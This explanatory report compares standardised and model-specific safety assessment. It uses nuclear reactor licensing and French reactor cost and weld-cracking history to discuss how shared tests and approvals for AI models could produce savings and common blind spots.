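# Standard tests or model-by-model review: what nuclear licensing suggests for AI safety assessment

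## What can be standardised: the product, the test or the approval

Safety assessment means deciding whether a hazardous product is safe enough to build, sell or use. For a nuclear reactor, a government regulator makes that decision and issues a licence. For an advanced AI model, the developer runs many of the tests, and government institutes and outside specialists sometimes test it too. With each new reactor or model, assessors have to decide how much of the last assessment they can reuse.

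Approaches to assessment range from standardised to model-specific. In standardised assessment, assessors apply the same tests, scoring rules and thresholds to every product so that they can compare and reuse the results. In model-specific review, also called bespoke assessment, they design the examination around one AI model's abilities, safeguards and intended use.

A US rule of October 2026 illustrates how reuse works in practice. It lets a company applying to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a commercial reactor point to an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, both of which have demonstration programmes. The applicant must then explain how any change in the design, its hazards, its site or the underlying safety assumptions meets NRC requirements. The rule carries out an executive order in which President Trump directed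 the NRC to limit such reviews to new risks, leaving out those the other departments had already addressed. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the NRC clarified after public comment that applicants remain responsible for meeting every legal requirement. The rule saves more work when the two reactors are more alike, but it depends on someone identifying every difference between them.

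An applicant under that rule repeats a design, faces the same NRC requirements as other applicants, and relies on another department's decision. People call all three standardisation, but the first concerns the product, the second the test and the third the approval.

Standardising the product means building the same reactor again. Most of the benefit goes to the builder, whose crews and suppliers have done the job before, but the regulator also gains because a copy raises few new questions. Standardising the test means assessing every product against the same questions, however much the products differ. Standardising the approval means that one authority relies on another's decision. In its full form this is mutual recognition, where one authority accepts another's test results or approvals instead of repeating the work. Driving shows how easily one of these can be standardised without the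 others. Learners in one country sit the same test in many different cars, and a visitor may drive on a foreign licence without having sat the local test.

Most of the reactor evidence concerns the product. It covers costs, building times and defects in countries that built one design many times or many designs once each. Proposals for AI mostly concern the test and the approval. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the AI policy website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, suggests that companies could operate across borders more cheaply if evaluations varied little between regions. It does not propose that developers build the same model, so evidence on whether repeating a reactor design lowers costs does not directly support or undermine it. The reactor cases most relevant to AI are those in which a regulator certified a design in advance or drew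 on another country's review.

### How a regulator licenses a reactor

A reactor needs a series of official decisions before it produces power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards for its member states, sets out the usual order in a draft guide, *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026). The stages are site and design, construction, trial running, operation, dismantling, and release from regulatory control. The regulator asks about earthquakes, floods, neighbouring industry and the people who live near the site. It asks whether the design can control the nuclear reaction, remove heat and confine radioactive material, in accidents as well as in normal running. During construction, it checks that the builder follows the approved design. Before operation, it checks whether the company has the staff, procedures and emergency plans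 to run the plant.

Under the older American procedure, a company needed a construction permit and later an operating licence. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a brochure from the early 2000s, explains that the company worked out the final design during construction, so the regulator made its final decision on a partly built plant.

In 1989 the NRC added a licensing route that settles questions earlier. A company can obtain an early site permit without choosing a reactor and keep it for later use. A vendor can obtain a design certification, which approves a reactor design independently of any site. Later applicants for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, can rely on both approvals. Before the plant runs, the licensee must still complete inspections and tests and meet the criteria in its licence.

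Certification is worth having because it is hard to reopen. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, issues that the agency resolved during certification stay closed when a company later applies for a licence. The NRC can change a certified design only if the design broke the rules in force at the time, or if adequate protection of the public requires the change. The backgrounder also describes a weaker form of approval, the standard design approval, under which opponents could still contest the same issues at the licensing hearing. The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* extended the term of a certification from 15 years to 40, so an early judgement, right or wrong, now stands for much longer by default.

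A certified design can serve as a reference design. Because the regulator has already assessed it, a later reactor based on it needs full review only where it differs. The site always differs, so under the IAEA's draft guide the vendor states the limits of the site conditions that the design assumes, such as the strongest earthquake it can withstand. The regulator later checks that the real site falls within those limits.

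The American rules are changing. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) described a 553-page proposal to revise them. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported a narrower reform, under which the independent expert committee that used to review every application will concentrate on novel designs and other issues that matter for safety.

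Regulators also use reviews done in other countries. When one has finished reviewing a design, another can "leverage" the review, which the IAEA's *Collaborative Reviews and Effective Leveraging* defines as using it as an input to its own decision. The second regulator first has to establish where the two countries' rules differ, whether the vendor has submitted the same design to both, and how good the original review was. It also needs enough expert staff to judge that review, because it remains responsible for the result. This stops short of mutual recognition. The IAEA's *Regulatory Cooperation Toolkit* quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, as saying "We're not aiming at unison, as it's impossible".

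### Overnight cost and learning by doing

Analysts usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it at once and so pay no interest during construction. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes it as covering engineering, procurement and construction together with the owner's other costs. Analysts divide the total by the plant's capacity to compare plants of different sizes. A 1,000-megawatt reactor with an overnight cost of $5 billion comes to $5,000 per kilowatt. Two reactors with the same overnight cost can still cost their owners very different sums, because owners also pay interest. The World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power* notes that financing materially changes a plant's capital cost, depending on the interest rate and how long construction takes.

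The economic case for repeating a design rests on learning by doing, the gain in productivity that comes from practice. A crew that has built one reactor makes fewer mistakes on the next, and a supplier that has tooled up for a part can make another for less. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) traces the standard formula to a 1936 study of aeroplane production by Wright:

C(x) = C₁ · x⁻ᵇ

Here x is cumulative output, the number of units built so far. C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b is a constant that measures how fast costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ wherever on the curve one starts, so every doubling cuts the cost by the same fraction:

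learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives the learning rate for Wright's aeroplanes as 20%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. If reactor costs fell at the same rate and the first reactor cost $5,000 per kilowatt, the second would cost $4,000, the fourth $3,200 and the eighth $2,560. The first of these cuts requires one more reactor, while the last requires four more. A country that builds eight plants gets only three doublings, which provide little data for estimating a learning rate.

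The curve can describe rising costs as well as falling ones. Analysts estimate b from past data, and if costs rose as output grew, both b and the learning rate are negative. This possibility is central to the argument over French reactor costs. Real costs also scatter around the curve, so *Wright meets Markowitz* adds a random shock. Practice doesn't reduce all costs equally. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which uses the same curve to project the cost of fusion plants, ties learning to the costs that repetition should reduce, such as those of magnet modules and standardised buildings.

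Overnight cost combines any savings in the safety review with savings on concrete, steel and labour. A falling cost curve is therefore decent evidence about the effect of repeated building on cost, but it cannot by itself show that a shared test or a shared approval saved anything.

### How assessors examine an AI model

An AI developer trains a model, finds out what it can do, and decides whether and how to release it. Unlike a nuclear reactor, the model doesn't need a site or physical construction.

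A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, is the cheapest way to test a model. Testers can run it on any number of models and rank the models by score. An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of tests, with instructions for running and scoring them, that assessors apply to many models. Both are clearly standard tests, and nearly all the work of devising them can be reused from one model to the next.

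Much less carries over in expert red-teaming. Specialists try to make the model do something it should refuse, changing their approach as they learn which attacks work. What they find depends on their skill, time and access to the system, so two teams can get different results on the same model.

Tests of dangerous capabilities ask how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by carrying out a cyberattack or supplying missing steps in making a biological weapon. Testers often want a version with its safeguards switched off, because refusals hide what the model can do. They may use a common set of tasks or write new ones for the model being tested. The developer usually reports the results in a system card, a public document that accompanies a release and describes the model, the tests and the safeguards.

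Test results alone do not settle whether a model is safe enough, so somebody has to argue from the results to that conclusion. A safety case is a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted the idea for individual models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, say that safety cases usually consist of claims, arguments and evidence. The claim might be that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, and the evidence might be its low score on a set of hacking tasks. The argument is the reasoning that links failure on those tasks to failure against a real target, and it is generally the part that most needs scrutiny.

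Lee and colleagues also explain why the safety case method is hard to transfer from engineering to AI. Engineers specify an aircraft control system before they build it, and once they have checked it against the specification, the safety case largely holds until the next design change. AI developers discover a model's capabilities after training. Its behaviour then shifts with users' prompts and further tuning, and a business that builds on someone else's model may find that the supplier has changed it since the assessment. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates that would standardise the structure of a safety case and leave the claims and evidence to each system.

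Nuclear regulators face a similar choice. Cantero, Poletto Antonacci and colleagues, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, contrast prescriptive rules, which specify the method, with performance-based rules, which set a limit on risk and leave the method to the designer. A standard test fits a prescriptive rule well. Under a performance-based rule, the designer has to argue that the design stays within the limit, and the regulator has to review that argument.

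The OECD-hosted roadmap calls for evaluators to "balance standardisation and customisation", chiefly to allow for different languages, cultures and uses. It also repeats a more basic concern from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, that current evaluations often fail to anticipate how models perform in the real world, sometimes because the test environment differs from it. If many assessors use a test with this weakness, all their assessments will have it.

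### Common-cause failures and blind spots

Suppose a house has three smoke alarms from a factory batch in which every sensor is defective. In a fire, all three stay silent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one underlying fault disables several supposedly separate systems or safeguards. Suppose too that the owner tested the alarms every month and they always passed, because the test button checks the battery and the horn but not the sensor. The defect is a blind spot, a fault that an assessment method cannot detect and that everyone relying on that method therefore misses. Pressing the button more often, or having a neighbour press it, would not have revealed the defect.

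If each alarm failed one time in a hundred, independently of the others, all three would fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the whole batch is defective, the risk of total failure rises to roughly one in a thousand, and installing more alarms from that batch barely lowers it. Reactor designers rely on the same logic when they put several levels of protection between the fuel and the public, and the IAEA's draft guide treats the independence of those levels as necessary.

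Every copy of a standardised product has the same design defects, but once a fault is found in one plant, the owners of the others know to look for it. The draft guide therefore lists experience at similar installations among the reasons to reassess a plant. If a shared test omits a danger, AI models from rival developers can all pass it while posing that danger, even if they have little in common internally. An authority that accepts another's approval also accepts whatever the other overlooked.

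The IAEA's advice on cooperation between regulators is relevant to this last risk because it compares the effort saved by two kinds of review. In a joint review, regulators divide the topics among themselves and rely on one another's conclusions. The IAEA expects large savings when three or more take part. In a collaborative review, each regulator examines every topic itself and then compares notes. The IAEA expects modest or even negative savings from this, but it considers the repeated independent examination a contribution to safety. These savings are expected, not measured. Still, a joint review saves effort largely by removing the second and third examinations of each topic, which could catch another regulator's mistake.

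## France: repeated reactor designs and what they cost

France built its nuclear fleet by ordering a few reactor designs many times. From the early 1970s, the state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 pressurised-water reactors in six series. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel without boiling. By 2000, when the programme was complete, the 58 reactors supplied close to 80% of the country's electricity.

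EDF also acted as its own architect-engineer, managing the design and construction of its plants. Many American utilities hired an outside company for that job, but EDF employed thousands of engineers. It bought its reactors from one manufacturer, Framatome, which at first worked from proven American designs under a licence from Westinghouse. Marcel Boiteux, a former head of EDF, attributed the programme's success to the size of the orders, the repetition, EDF's control of the engineering, and a cost discipline that "extends to the beefsteak", meaning the food in the site canteens (cited in Grubler 2012, *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*).

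The table gives Grubler's figures for the six series. Costs are his best estimates, in thousands of 1998 francs per kilowatt.

| Series | Reactors | Built | Typical size (MW) | Mean building time (months) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 1971–1979 | 900 | 63 | 4.9 |
| CP1 | 18 | 1974–1985 | 900 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 10 | 1976–1987 | 900 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 | 8 | 1977–1986 | 1,330 | 78 | 6.9 |
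| P'4 | 12 | 1979–1993 | 1,300 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 | 4 | 1984–1999 | 1,500 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

The lower N4 figure leaves out Civaux 2, an unusually expensive reactor. French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months in the American sample Grubler uses. But each French series took longer to build than the one before, and Grubler estimates that each also cost more.

### How steeply costs rose

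Grubler first published his cost estimates in 2009, when the available data did not give costs for individual reactors. He therefore worked backwards from EDF's total construction spending each year. He knew when each reactor was under construction and roughly how spending rises and falls during construction, and he used a computer model to find the reactor costs that best fitted the yearly totals. He estimated that the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of about 2.5 even without the N4 reactors, and by a factor of nearly three with them, still excluding Civaux 2. In the subtitle of his 2010 paper, he called this "a case of negative learning by doing".

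If his estimates are right, costs began rising before any major redesign. The three 900-megawatt series were close copies of one another, yet the last cost about a third more per kilowatt than the first and took only four months longer to build. Either something other than the design was pushing costs up, or his method assigned some of the spending to the wrong reactors.

In 2012, the Cour des comptes, France's state audit office, published better data on the fleet's construction costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) used these data in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the cost escalation. In a conference abstract on the same work, they put the rise between the first unit and the last at about 1.5 times. They also found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type.

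The choice of end points affects these multiples a good deal. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, added engineering costs supplied by EDF to the audit figures. They report €920 per kilowatt for Tricastin 3 and 4, finished in 1980, and €2,200 for Chooz 1 and 2, finished in 2000, both in 2010 euros. That is a rise of 2.4 times, but between two selected pairs, and not between the first unit and the last. (Their paper prints these costs per megawatt, which must be a slip, since a 900-megawatt reactor would then have cost less than a million euros.)

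Costs can fall within every series and still rise across the programme. Suppose the first reactor in one series costs 100 and the last costs 85, and the next series starts at 130 and ends at 115. A single learning curve fitted to both series slopes upwards, so an analyst would report negative learning even though the builders improved each time they repeated a design. Grubler's general result and the finding of Escobar Rangel and Lévêque are therefore compatible, though they still differ on how much costs rose.

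Repeating designs may even have hidden part of the rise in costs. Berthélemy's later study, *How to reduce the construction costs of Gen-III nuclear reactors*, adjusted the French figures for reactor size, savings within a series and the extra cost of the first reactor of a kind. After these adjustments, costs rose more steeply than the audit data suggest. So something was making French reactors more expensive throughout, and building in series offset some of the increase.

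### Separating repetition from delay

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tried to measure how much repeating reactor designs saved, using 128 observations. Of these, 99 are individual American reactors and 29 are pairs of French reactors, because the French auditors had published costs for pairs of the country's 58 reactors.

Cost and building time influence each other. Delays leave crews and equipment idle at the owner's expense, while a utility in a hurry may pay extra to finish early. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel therefore estimated two linked equations. Without most of the control variables, they look like this:

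ln(time) = β₁ · ln(D) + β₂ · H + β₃ · ln(E) + …

ln(cost) = α₁ · ln(time) + α₂ · H + α₃ · ln(E) + …

D is the expected growth in electricity demand, H measures how concentrated construction is on a few models, and E is experience, counted in completed reactors. D appears only in the first equation because it is an instrument, a variable that affects cost only by changing building time. It changes building time because a utility that expects demand to grow fast wants its plant sooner. The second equation relates cost to the building time predicted by the first, which removes the effect of cost on building time.

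The method fails if demand growth affects cost by some other route. For example, fast growth could also keep suppliers busy and raise their prices. The controls for wages, cement prices and the number of reactors under construction partly address this, but with only one instrument, nobody can use the data to test the assumption that no other route exists.

For H, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists normally use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. They took each model's share of the reactors under construction in a country, squared it, and added up the squares:

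H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is 1 if every reactor under construction is the same model, and 0.25 if four models have equal shares. H averaged 0.47 for French reactors and 0.15 for American ones.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013) divided reactor-building experience into four kinds, according to whether it came from the same architect-engineer and whether it came from the same model. Only the same architect-engineer's experience with the same model clearly reduced cost. When they pooled a firm's experience across all models, or a model's history across all firms, the effect on cost was no longer statistically significant. Experience with other models was associated with longer building times. In the abstract of the journal version, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) again report that savings from experience were significant only for models built by the same architect-engineer.

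The size of that saving needs some care. In the main model, the direct coefficient of cost on this kind of experience is −0.142. Experience also has a tiny, statistically insignificant effect on building time, 0.009, and the coefficient of cost on building time is 1.933. The total effect is

−0.142 + 1.933 × 0.009 ≈ −0.124

so 1% more experience goes with a cost about 0.124% lower. The working paper then says that the second unit of a model should cost 12.4% less than the first, which simply multiplies the effect of a 1% increase by 100. The abstract of the 2015 version gives no percentage. A doubling is too large a step for that shortcut. If b is 0.124 in Wright's formula, the learning rate is

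1 − 2^(−0.124) ≈ 8.2%

If the first reactor cost €2,000 per kilowatt, the second would cost about €1,835, the fourth €1,685 and the eighth €1,545. If 12.4% were the saving from each doubling of the number built, the eighth would cost €1,345.

The estimated saving on the second unit is less certain than the later savings. The first unit has no predecessors, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the estimate depends heavily on the form of the equation. In one robustness check, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel replaced the logarithm with 1/(1 + E), which is defined at zero. The resulting coefficients imply that the second unit costs about 14% less than the first, but that the total saving cannot exceed about 26%, however many copies follow. The 12.4% figure is therefore plausible for the second unit but a poor estimate of the saving from each later doubling.

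Concentrating on fewer models also shortened construction. The coefficient on H in the building-time regression is −0.566. Moving from the American average of H to the French one would cut the mean American building time by about 17%, from 9.3 years to 7.7. The French mean was 6.5 years. The pattern held when Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel added Canada, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, for which they had building times but no costs.

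It is less certain that the shorter schedules made reactors cheaper overall. In the main model, concentration directly raises cost by a statistically insignificant amount, and the saving from faster construction outweighs this increase. When Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel let each country have its own time trend, the direct effect becomes larger and statistically significant, and the coefficients imply that concentration slightly raises cost overall. With those trends included, repeating a model with the same architect-engineer still lowers cost by about 9% per doubling.

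Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel suggest two reasons why building a variety of reactor designs slows construction. Suppliers struggle to deliver many different parts, and the safety authority has to assess the risks of each model, which delays licensing and monitoring. The second reason would imply that standard designs save regulators work, but the study did not measure licensing effort and cannot separate its effect from that of the supply problem. The licensing explanation is a reasonable conjecture, and they build on it when they propose that countries certify reactor designs jointly.

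### Why the later series cost more

The main model's coefficients imply that increasing a reactor's size from 900 to 1,300 megawatts should reduce the cost per kilowatt by about 18%, even after allowing for the longer construction. French costs per kilowatt rose as reactors got larger, so size alone cannot explain the increase.

Grubler mostly blames design changes. The P4 reactors were larger but still followed Westinghouse's design. For the P'4 series, EDF accepted many alterations that replaced American features with French ones, and the N4 was a new French design. He thinks almost none of the earlier experience carried over to it. Only four N4 reactors were built, which left little chance to recover the cost of starting again. France had also overestimated how much capacity it needed. After 1981, EDF ordered fewer plants and stretched out construction, partly to keep its skilled workforce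 together.

Researchers disagree about how much safety contributed. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used each country's stock of nuclear patents to measure innovation, and found that 1% more patents went with costs about 1.4% higher. Innovation makes equipment cheaper in most energy technologies, and they attribute the different pattern in nuclear power to safety regulation, which they think steered innovation towards safer and more complicated plants. Grubler accepts that the newer designs were safer in some respects but says that safety was never a prime motive for the changes. In his account, EDF wanted more output, French manufacturers wanted more of the work, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted technological leadership.

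The patent result cannot settle this dispute, because a national count of patents does not distinguish a better emergency cooling system from a larger turbine, and it may reflect other changes over the same years. Grubler relies on the history of the design decisions, which is better evidence about motives, but features added for commercial reasons may still have needed expensive safety work. The dispute matters because the savings from freezing a design have to be weighed against any safety improvements the freeze would have prevented. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel say that their results do not show the best pace of change.

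### Flamanville 3 and the EPR2 series

France's next reactor, Flamanville 3, used another design new to the country, the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR). EDF began building it in 2007, eight years after construction of the N4 series ended. In 2006, EDF had expected construction to cost about €3.3 billion and the plant to be connected to the grid in mid-2012. According to the Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025), EDF raised its cost estimate nine times, to €13.2 billion in 2015 euros, and connected the plant in December 2024. The auditors put the total cost at €23.7 billion in 2023 euros, including finance.

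A comparison with the older fleet has to exclude financing costs. EDF's own figure for this "overnight" cost, also from the audit, is €18.4 billion in 2023 euros. The reactor produced 1,669 megawatts when it first reached full power, according to EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025), so the overnight cost was about €11,000 per kilowatt. After adjusting for inflation, that is three to four times the cost per kilowatt of the Chooz reactors, depending on whether the owner's costs are included along with construction.

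Flamanville 3 provides little evidence about the value of repetition, because EDF was repeating almost nothing. The Cour des comptes had already criticised EDF for weak oversight of the project and the authorities for being slow to notice that the industry had lost technical skills. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, lists the lessons that France drew in *French lessons learning from a different approach to nuclear energy* (2025). The first is to design for ease of building instead of "innovation and unnecessary safety features". A regulator has to decide which safety features are unnecessary.

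EDF now plans to return to building in series. Its EPR2 is a simplified EPR, and it intends to build six, in pairs, at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey. The Cour des comptes breaks down two successive estimates, both in billions of 2020 euros and without finance:

| | Estimate published in 2022 | Estimate of late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Penly (first pair) | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| Gravelines (second pair) | 15.8 | 18.1 |
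| Bugey (third pair) | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| Total | 51.7 | 67.4 |

The breakdown shows how much EDF expects to save through experience. At the historical estimate of an 8% saving per doubling, the second pair would cost 8% less than the first and the third about 13% less. EDF's 2022 estimate was close to this, with slightly smaller savings of 7% and 9%. In its later estimate, the savings are 23% and 28%. From the earlier estimate to the later one, the cost of the first pair rose by 40% and that of the third by only 10%. EDF may have good reasons for this, since a first pair has one-off costs that later pairs avoid. But the new total depends on costs falling about twice as much from the first pair to the third as the historical estimate suggests.

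The timetable makes such savings harder to achieve. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel counted experience from completed reactors. In the late-2023 schedule, the first Penly reactor starts up in July 2038 and the first at Gravelines nine months later. EDF's crews would therefore have to apply lessons from one site at the next before the first is finished. The government's nuclear delegation called the building times for the later pairs ambitious.

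The estimate has since risen again. EDF (2025) put the six reactors at €72.8 billion in 2020 euros, 41% above the figure published in 2022. It planned to start up the others at intervals of 12 to 18 months after the first. In November 2026 the Cour des comptes put the cost at €84 billion in 2025 euros (World Nuclear News, *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns*, 2026). The increase probably reflects inflation rather than a further overrun, because the auditors had earlier converted €67.4 billion in 2020 euros to €79.9 billion in 2023 euros, and the same adjustment would take €72.8 billion past €84 billion.

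ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) gives a figure of €84 billion, or about €8,750 per kilowatt if each reactor has a capacity of 1.6 gigawatts. That would be clearly less than Flamanville 3 cost, but still far more than any reactor in the old fleet. Bembaron (2026), in *72.8 billion euros according to EDF, 680 billion according to Greenpeace*, cites much larger totals of €114–161.8 billion from the draft 2027 budget and €380–650 billion from Greenpeace for the whole nuclear revival. These totals are comparable to an overnight cost only if they exclude the same items. EDF has yet to make its final investment decision, which Deye (2026), in *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie*, expected by the end of 2026.

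France's safety reviewers hope to save effort on the EPR2 as well. In 2023 the IRSN, the institute that advised the nuclear regulator, wrote that it would have to reuse its earlier reviews as much as possible, especially the one of Flamanville 3, which treats the older plant as a reference design. Experience from EPRs abroad has been harder to use. According to the Cour des comptes, the IRSN complained that some countries' confidentiality clauses kept it from getting raw operating data, which delayed its reviews and might have weakened their conclusions. EDF's board had also discussed how hard it was to get information about incidents at the two EPRs at Taishan in China. The first of them ran poorly for three years, and the auditors say that a design flaw in the bottom of the reactor vessel, common to all EPRs, may have contributed.

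## France: cracks found across a standard fleet

EDF's older fleet also had a shared fault. In October 2021, EDF was running 56 reactors, after closing the two at Fessenheim. That month, inspectors found signs of cracking beside a weld at Civaux 1, one of the four N4 reactors. The weld was in a safety-injection pipe, which carries emergency cooling water to the reactor. Operators could not have shut off a leak at the weld because it was between the main cooling circuit and the first valve.

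EDF at first thought the crack was thermal fatigue, which is cracking from repeated heating and cooling. It cut out the weld, and in December laboratory tests showed that the cause was stress corrosion, in which tension and chemical surroundings together crack a metal that could withstand either alone. The crack ran all the way around the pipe and was up to 5.6 mm deep in a wall about 25 mm thick, according to *Recommendations Following the Discovery of Intergranular Stress Corrosion Cracks* (2023), a report by WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators. Engineers later calculated that a crack of this shape could become critical at about 5 mm.

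EDF found similar defects at the other three N4 reactors and at Penly 1, which belongs to the P'4 series. According to WENRA, it shut all four N4 reactors because it could not measure the depth of these cracks without cutting out the pipe, and because its safety analysis covered the failure of one such pipe but not two at once. Stress corrosion could weaken several pipes, so two breaks at once had become a plausible common-cause failure. Further analysis in 2022 showed that French reactors could keep the core cool even with two safety-injection pipes broken.

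EDF also reviewed its old inspection results. ASN, France's nuclear regulator at the time, reported in its notice *Stress corrosion phenomenon* (2022) that some signals inspectors had classed as spurious could have been stress corrosion. Because of these signals, EDF picked six reactors for early inspection. Altogether it shut about fifteen reactors or kept them offline for longer. In July 2022 ASN accepted EDF's plan to inspect the whole fleet by 2025, starting with the most susceptible pipes.

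### Why routine inspections missed the cracks

EDF had been inspecting these pipes every ten years, but it was looking for thermal fatigue. They were made of low-carbon stainless steel, which engineers considered resistant to stress corrosion. The few known cases in pressurised-water reactors involved unusual conditions, such as steel that was heavily deformed while cold during manufacture.

Because of this expectation, technicians used a simple ultrasonic probe that EDF had qualified for fatigue cracks, which tend to return a clearer echo. The probe detected some stress-corrosion cracks but missed others. It could not measure their depth and did not record the signal for later review. EDF tried lowering the detection threshold, but the probe then flagged too many undamaged welds.

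Simon, the ASN official responsible for pressure vessels, told an American audience that EDF's first cracks were "accidentally discovered" (Simon (2024), in *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*). During the old inspections, nobody across the fleet was looking for such faults, but the probe sometimes detected them anyway. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2023 that inspectors had dismissed such signals at other N4 reactors during earlier ten-year inspections.

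EDF's new ultrasonic method uses a 32-element probe that travels round the weld on a rail and records the signal for a separate team to analyse. EDF tried it on about 140 welds, then cut them open and examined them in a laboratory to check the results. Sixty had stress-corrosion cracks. The method found every crack deeper than 2 mm and measured depth to within about 1.1 mm. This is good evidence that the method works, because the laboratory examination did not depend on ultrasound.

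### The lost output and its causes

EDF's reactors produced 279 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*. That was 81.7 TWh, or 23%, less than in 2021. The grid operator, RTE (2023), put the fleet's availability at 54%, compared with an average of 73% in 2015–2019. France became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980, as Zawya's *France's 2022 electricity production falls to 30-year low* reported, but there was no break in supply.

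Corrosion was only one cause of the outages. ASN's report on 2022 described them as partly foreseeable, because EDF was carrying out a major overhaul of the fleet and had postponed other maintenance during the pandemic. Roughly 27 gigawatts of capacity were missing on average, according to RTE figures published in Nuclear Engineering International. Planned maintenance accounted for 10.5 gigawatts, corrosion for 10.2, maintenance delayed by the pandemic for 2.8 and other causes for 3.9.

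These figures break down all the missing capacity rather than the fall in output from 2021, when EDF also had reactors down for maintenance. In 2022 the fleet produced about 8.2 TWh for each gigawatt available, so another 10.2 gigawatts would have produced about 83 TWh, roughly the size of the whole fall. Corrosion could therefore account for much of the fall even though it accounts for little more than a third of the missing capacity. The breakdown can't be exact, since some reactors were already shut for maintenance when EDF extended their outages to check the pipes.

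The financial damage was worse because EDF had to buy replacement power when European prices were very high, at an estimated cost of €29 billion according to Nuclear Engineering International. EDF lost €17.9 billion that year.

ASN had warned of such an event. In 2013 its president, Pierre-Franck Chevet, said that a generic fault, meaning one common to many reactors, could lead the regulator to require several to shut at once. He wanted the electricity system to have enough spare capacity to cope, as Enerzine reported. In its account of 2022, ASN recalled the warning and said that the corrosion outages illustrated the problem. Its successor, ASNR, repeated the point in its report on 2025, contrasting the extensive operating experience from a standardised fleet with the higher risk from a generic flaw in design, manufacturing or maintenance.

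### Differences between and within series

Pipe geometry largely determined which reactors had the most cracks. Hot water from the main circuit swirls some way into the branch pipes. If the swirl ends in a horizontal stretch, hot water settles above cooler water there, and the temperature difference bends the pipe and strains its welds. EDF found that the N4 and P'4 series had the most susceptible layouts, which put 16 of its 56 reactors at high risk. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon affecting nuclear power reactors* (2022) described the susceptibility of the other 40 as low to very low.

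The older reactors followed Westinghouse's designs more closely. Two French industry veterans told Nuclear Engineering International that designers of the later ones had been instructed to make the pipes more compact to cut construction costs. If that is right, departing from the earlier standard introduced the weakness, and the damage was limited because EDF had not rebuilt its older plants to the new layout. A fleet built entirely to the P'4 layout would probably have fared much worse, and one built entirely to the older layout much better, but EDF could not have known this when it chose the layouts.

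EDF found stress corrosion at units 2 and 3 of the Cattenom plant but not at units 1 and 4, although all four reactors share the P'4 design. These findings come from EDF data relayed in an American industry presentation, *Auxiliary Piping Stress Corrosion Cracking Operating Experience Focus Group and Industry Coordination* (Thomas, 2026). EDF thinks the hot water reaches different distances into the pipes, even in different loops of one reactor. If EDF had inspected only Cattenom 1 as a sample of the series, it might have concluded that the series was sound.

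The deepest cracks had yet another cause, weld repairs. In early 2023, EDF found a crack at Penly 1 that was 23 mm deep and went most of the way through the pipe wall. It was in a straight section where hot and cold water did not form layers, but the builders had repaired the weld twice during construction. Simon reported that by February 2024, every crack EDF had measured at 6 mm or more was in a repaired weld. Knowing the standard design had helped EDF find most of the cracks, but to find the deepest ones it had to search its construction records for repaired welds. It found 320 in the two affected safety systems, 69 of them highly susceptible to cracking.

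Other countries have not found cracking on this scale. Thomas reports no confirmed cases at 25 reactors with similar pipe layouts, mostly in the United States, and suggests that differences in steel and welding may explain why. Owners had found none in 1,027 welds inspected between 2010 and 2022, but many of those inspections may have shared the weakness of EDF's old method. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors examined 202 American and European welds with techniques meant for stress corrosion and also found none, which is better evidence.

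### One diagnosis and one repair

The standard design that spread the fault also helped EDF deal with it. Engineers learned from pipes cut out of a few reactors where to look in others, and a single task force handled the investigation, the new inspection method and the repairs. EDF decided to replace the susceptible pipes across the P'4 series without first finding a crack in each reactor, an "industrial approach" that it said made repairs easier to schedule. ASN reported that EDF left only Cattenom 4 for a later decision, because laboratory tests had found no cracks there.

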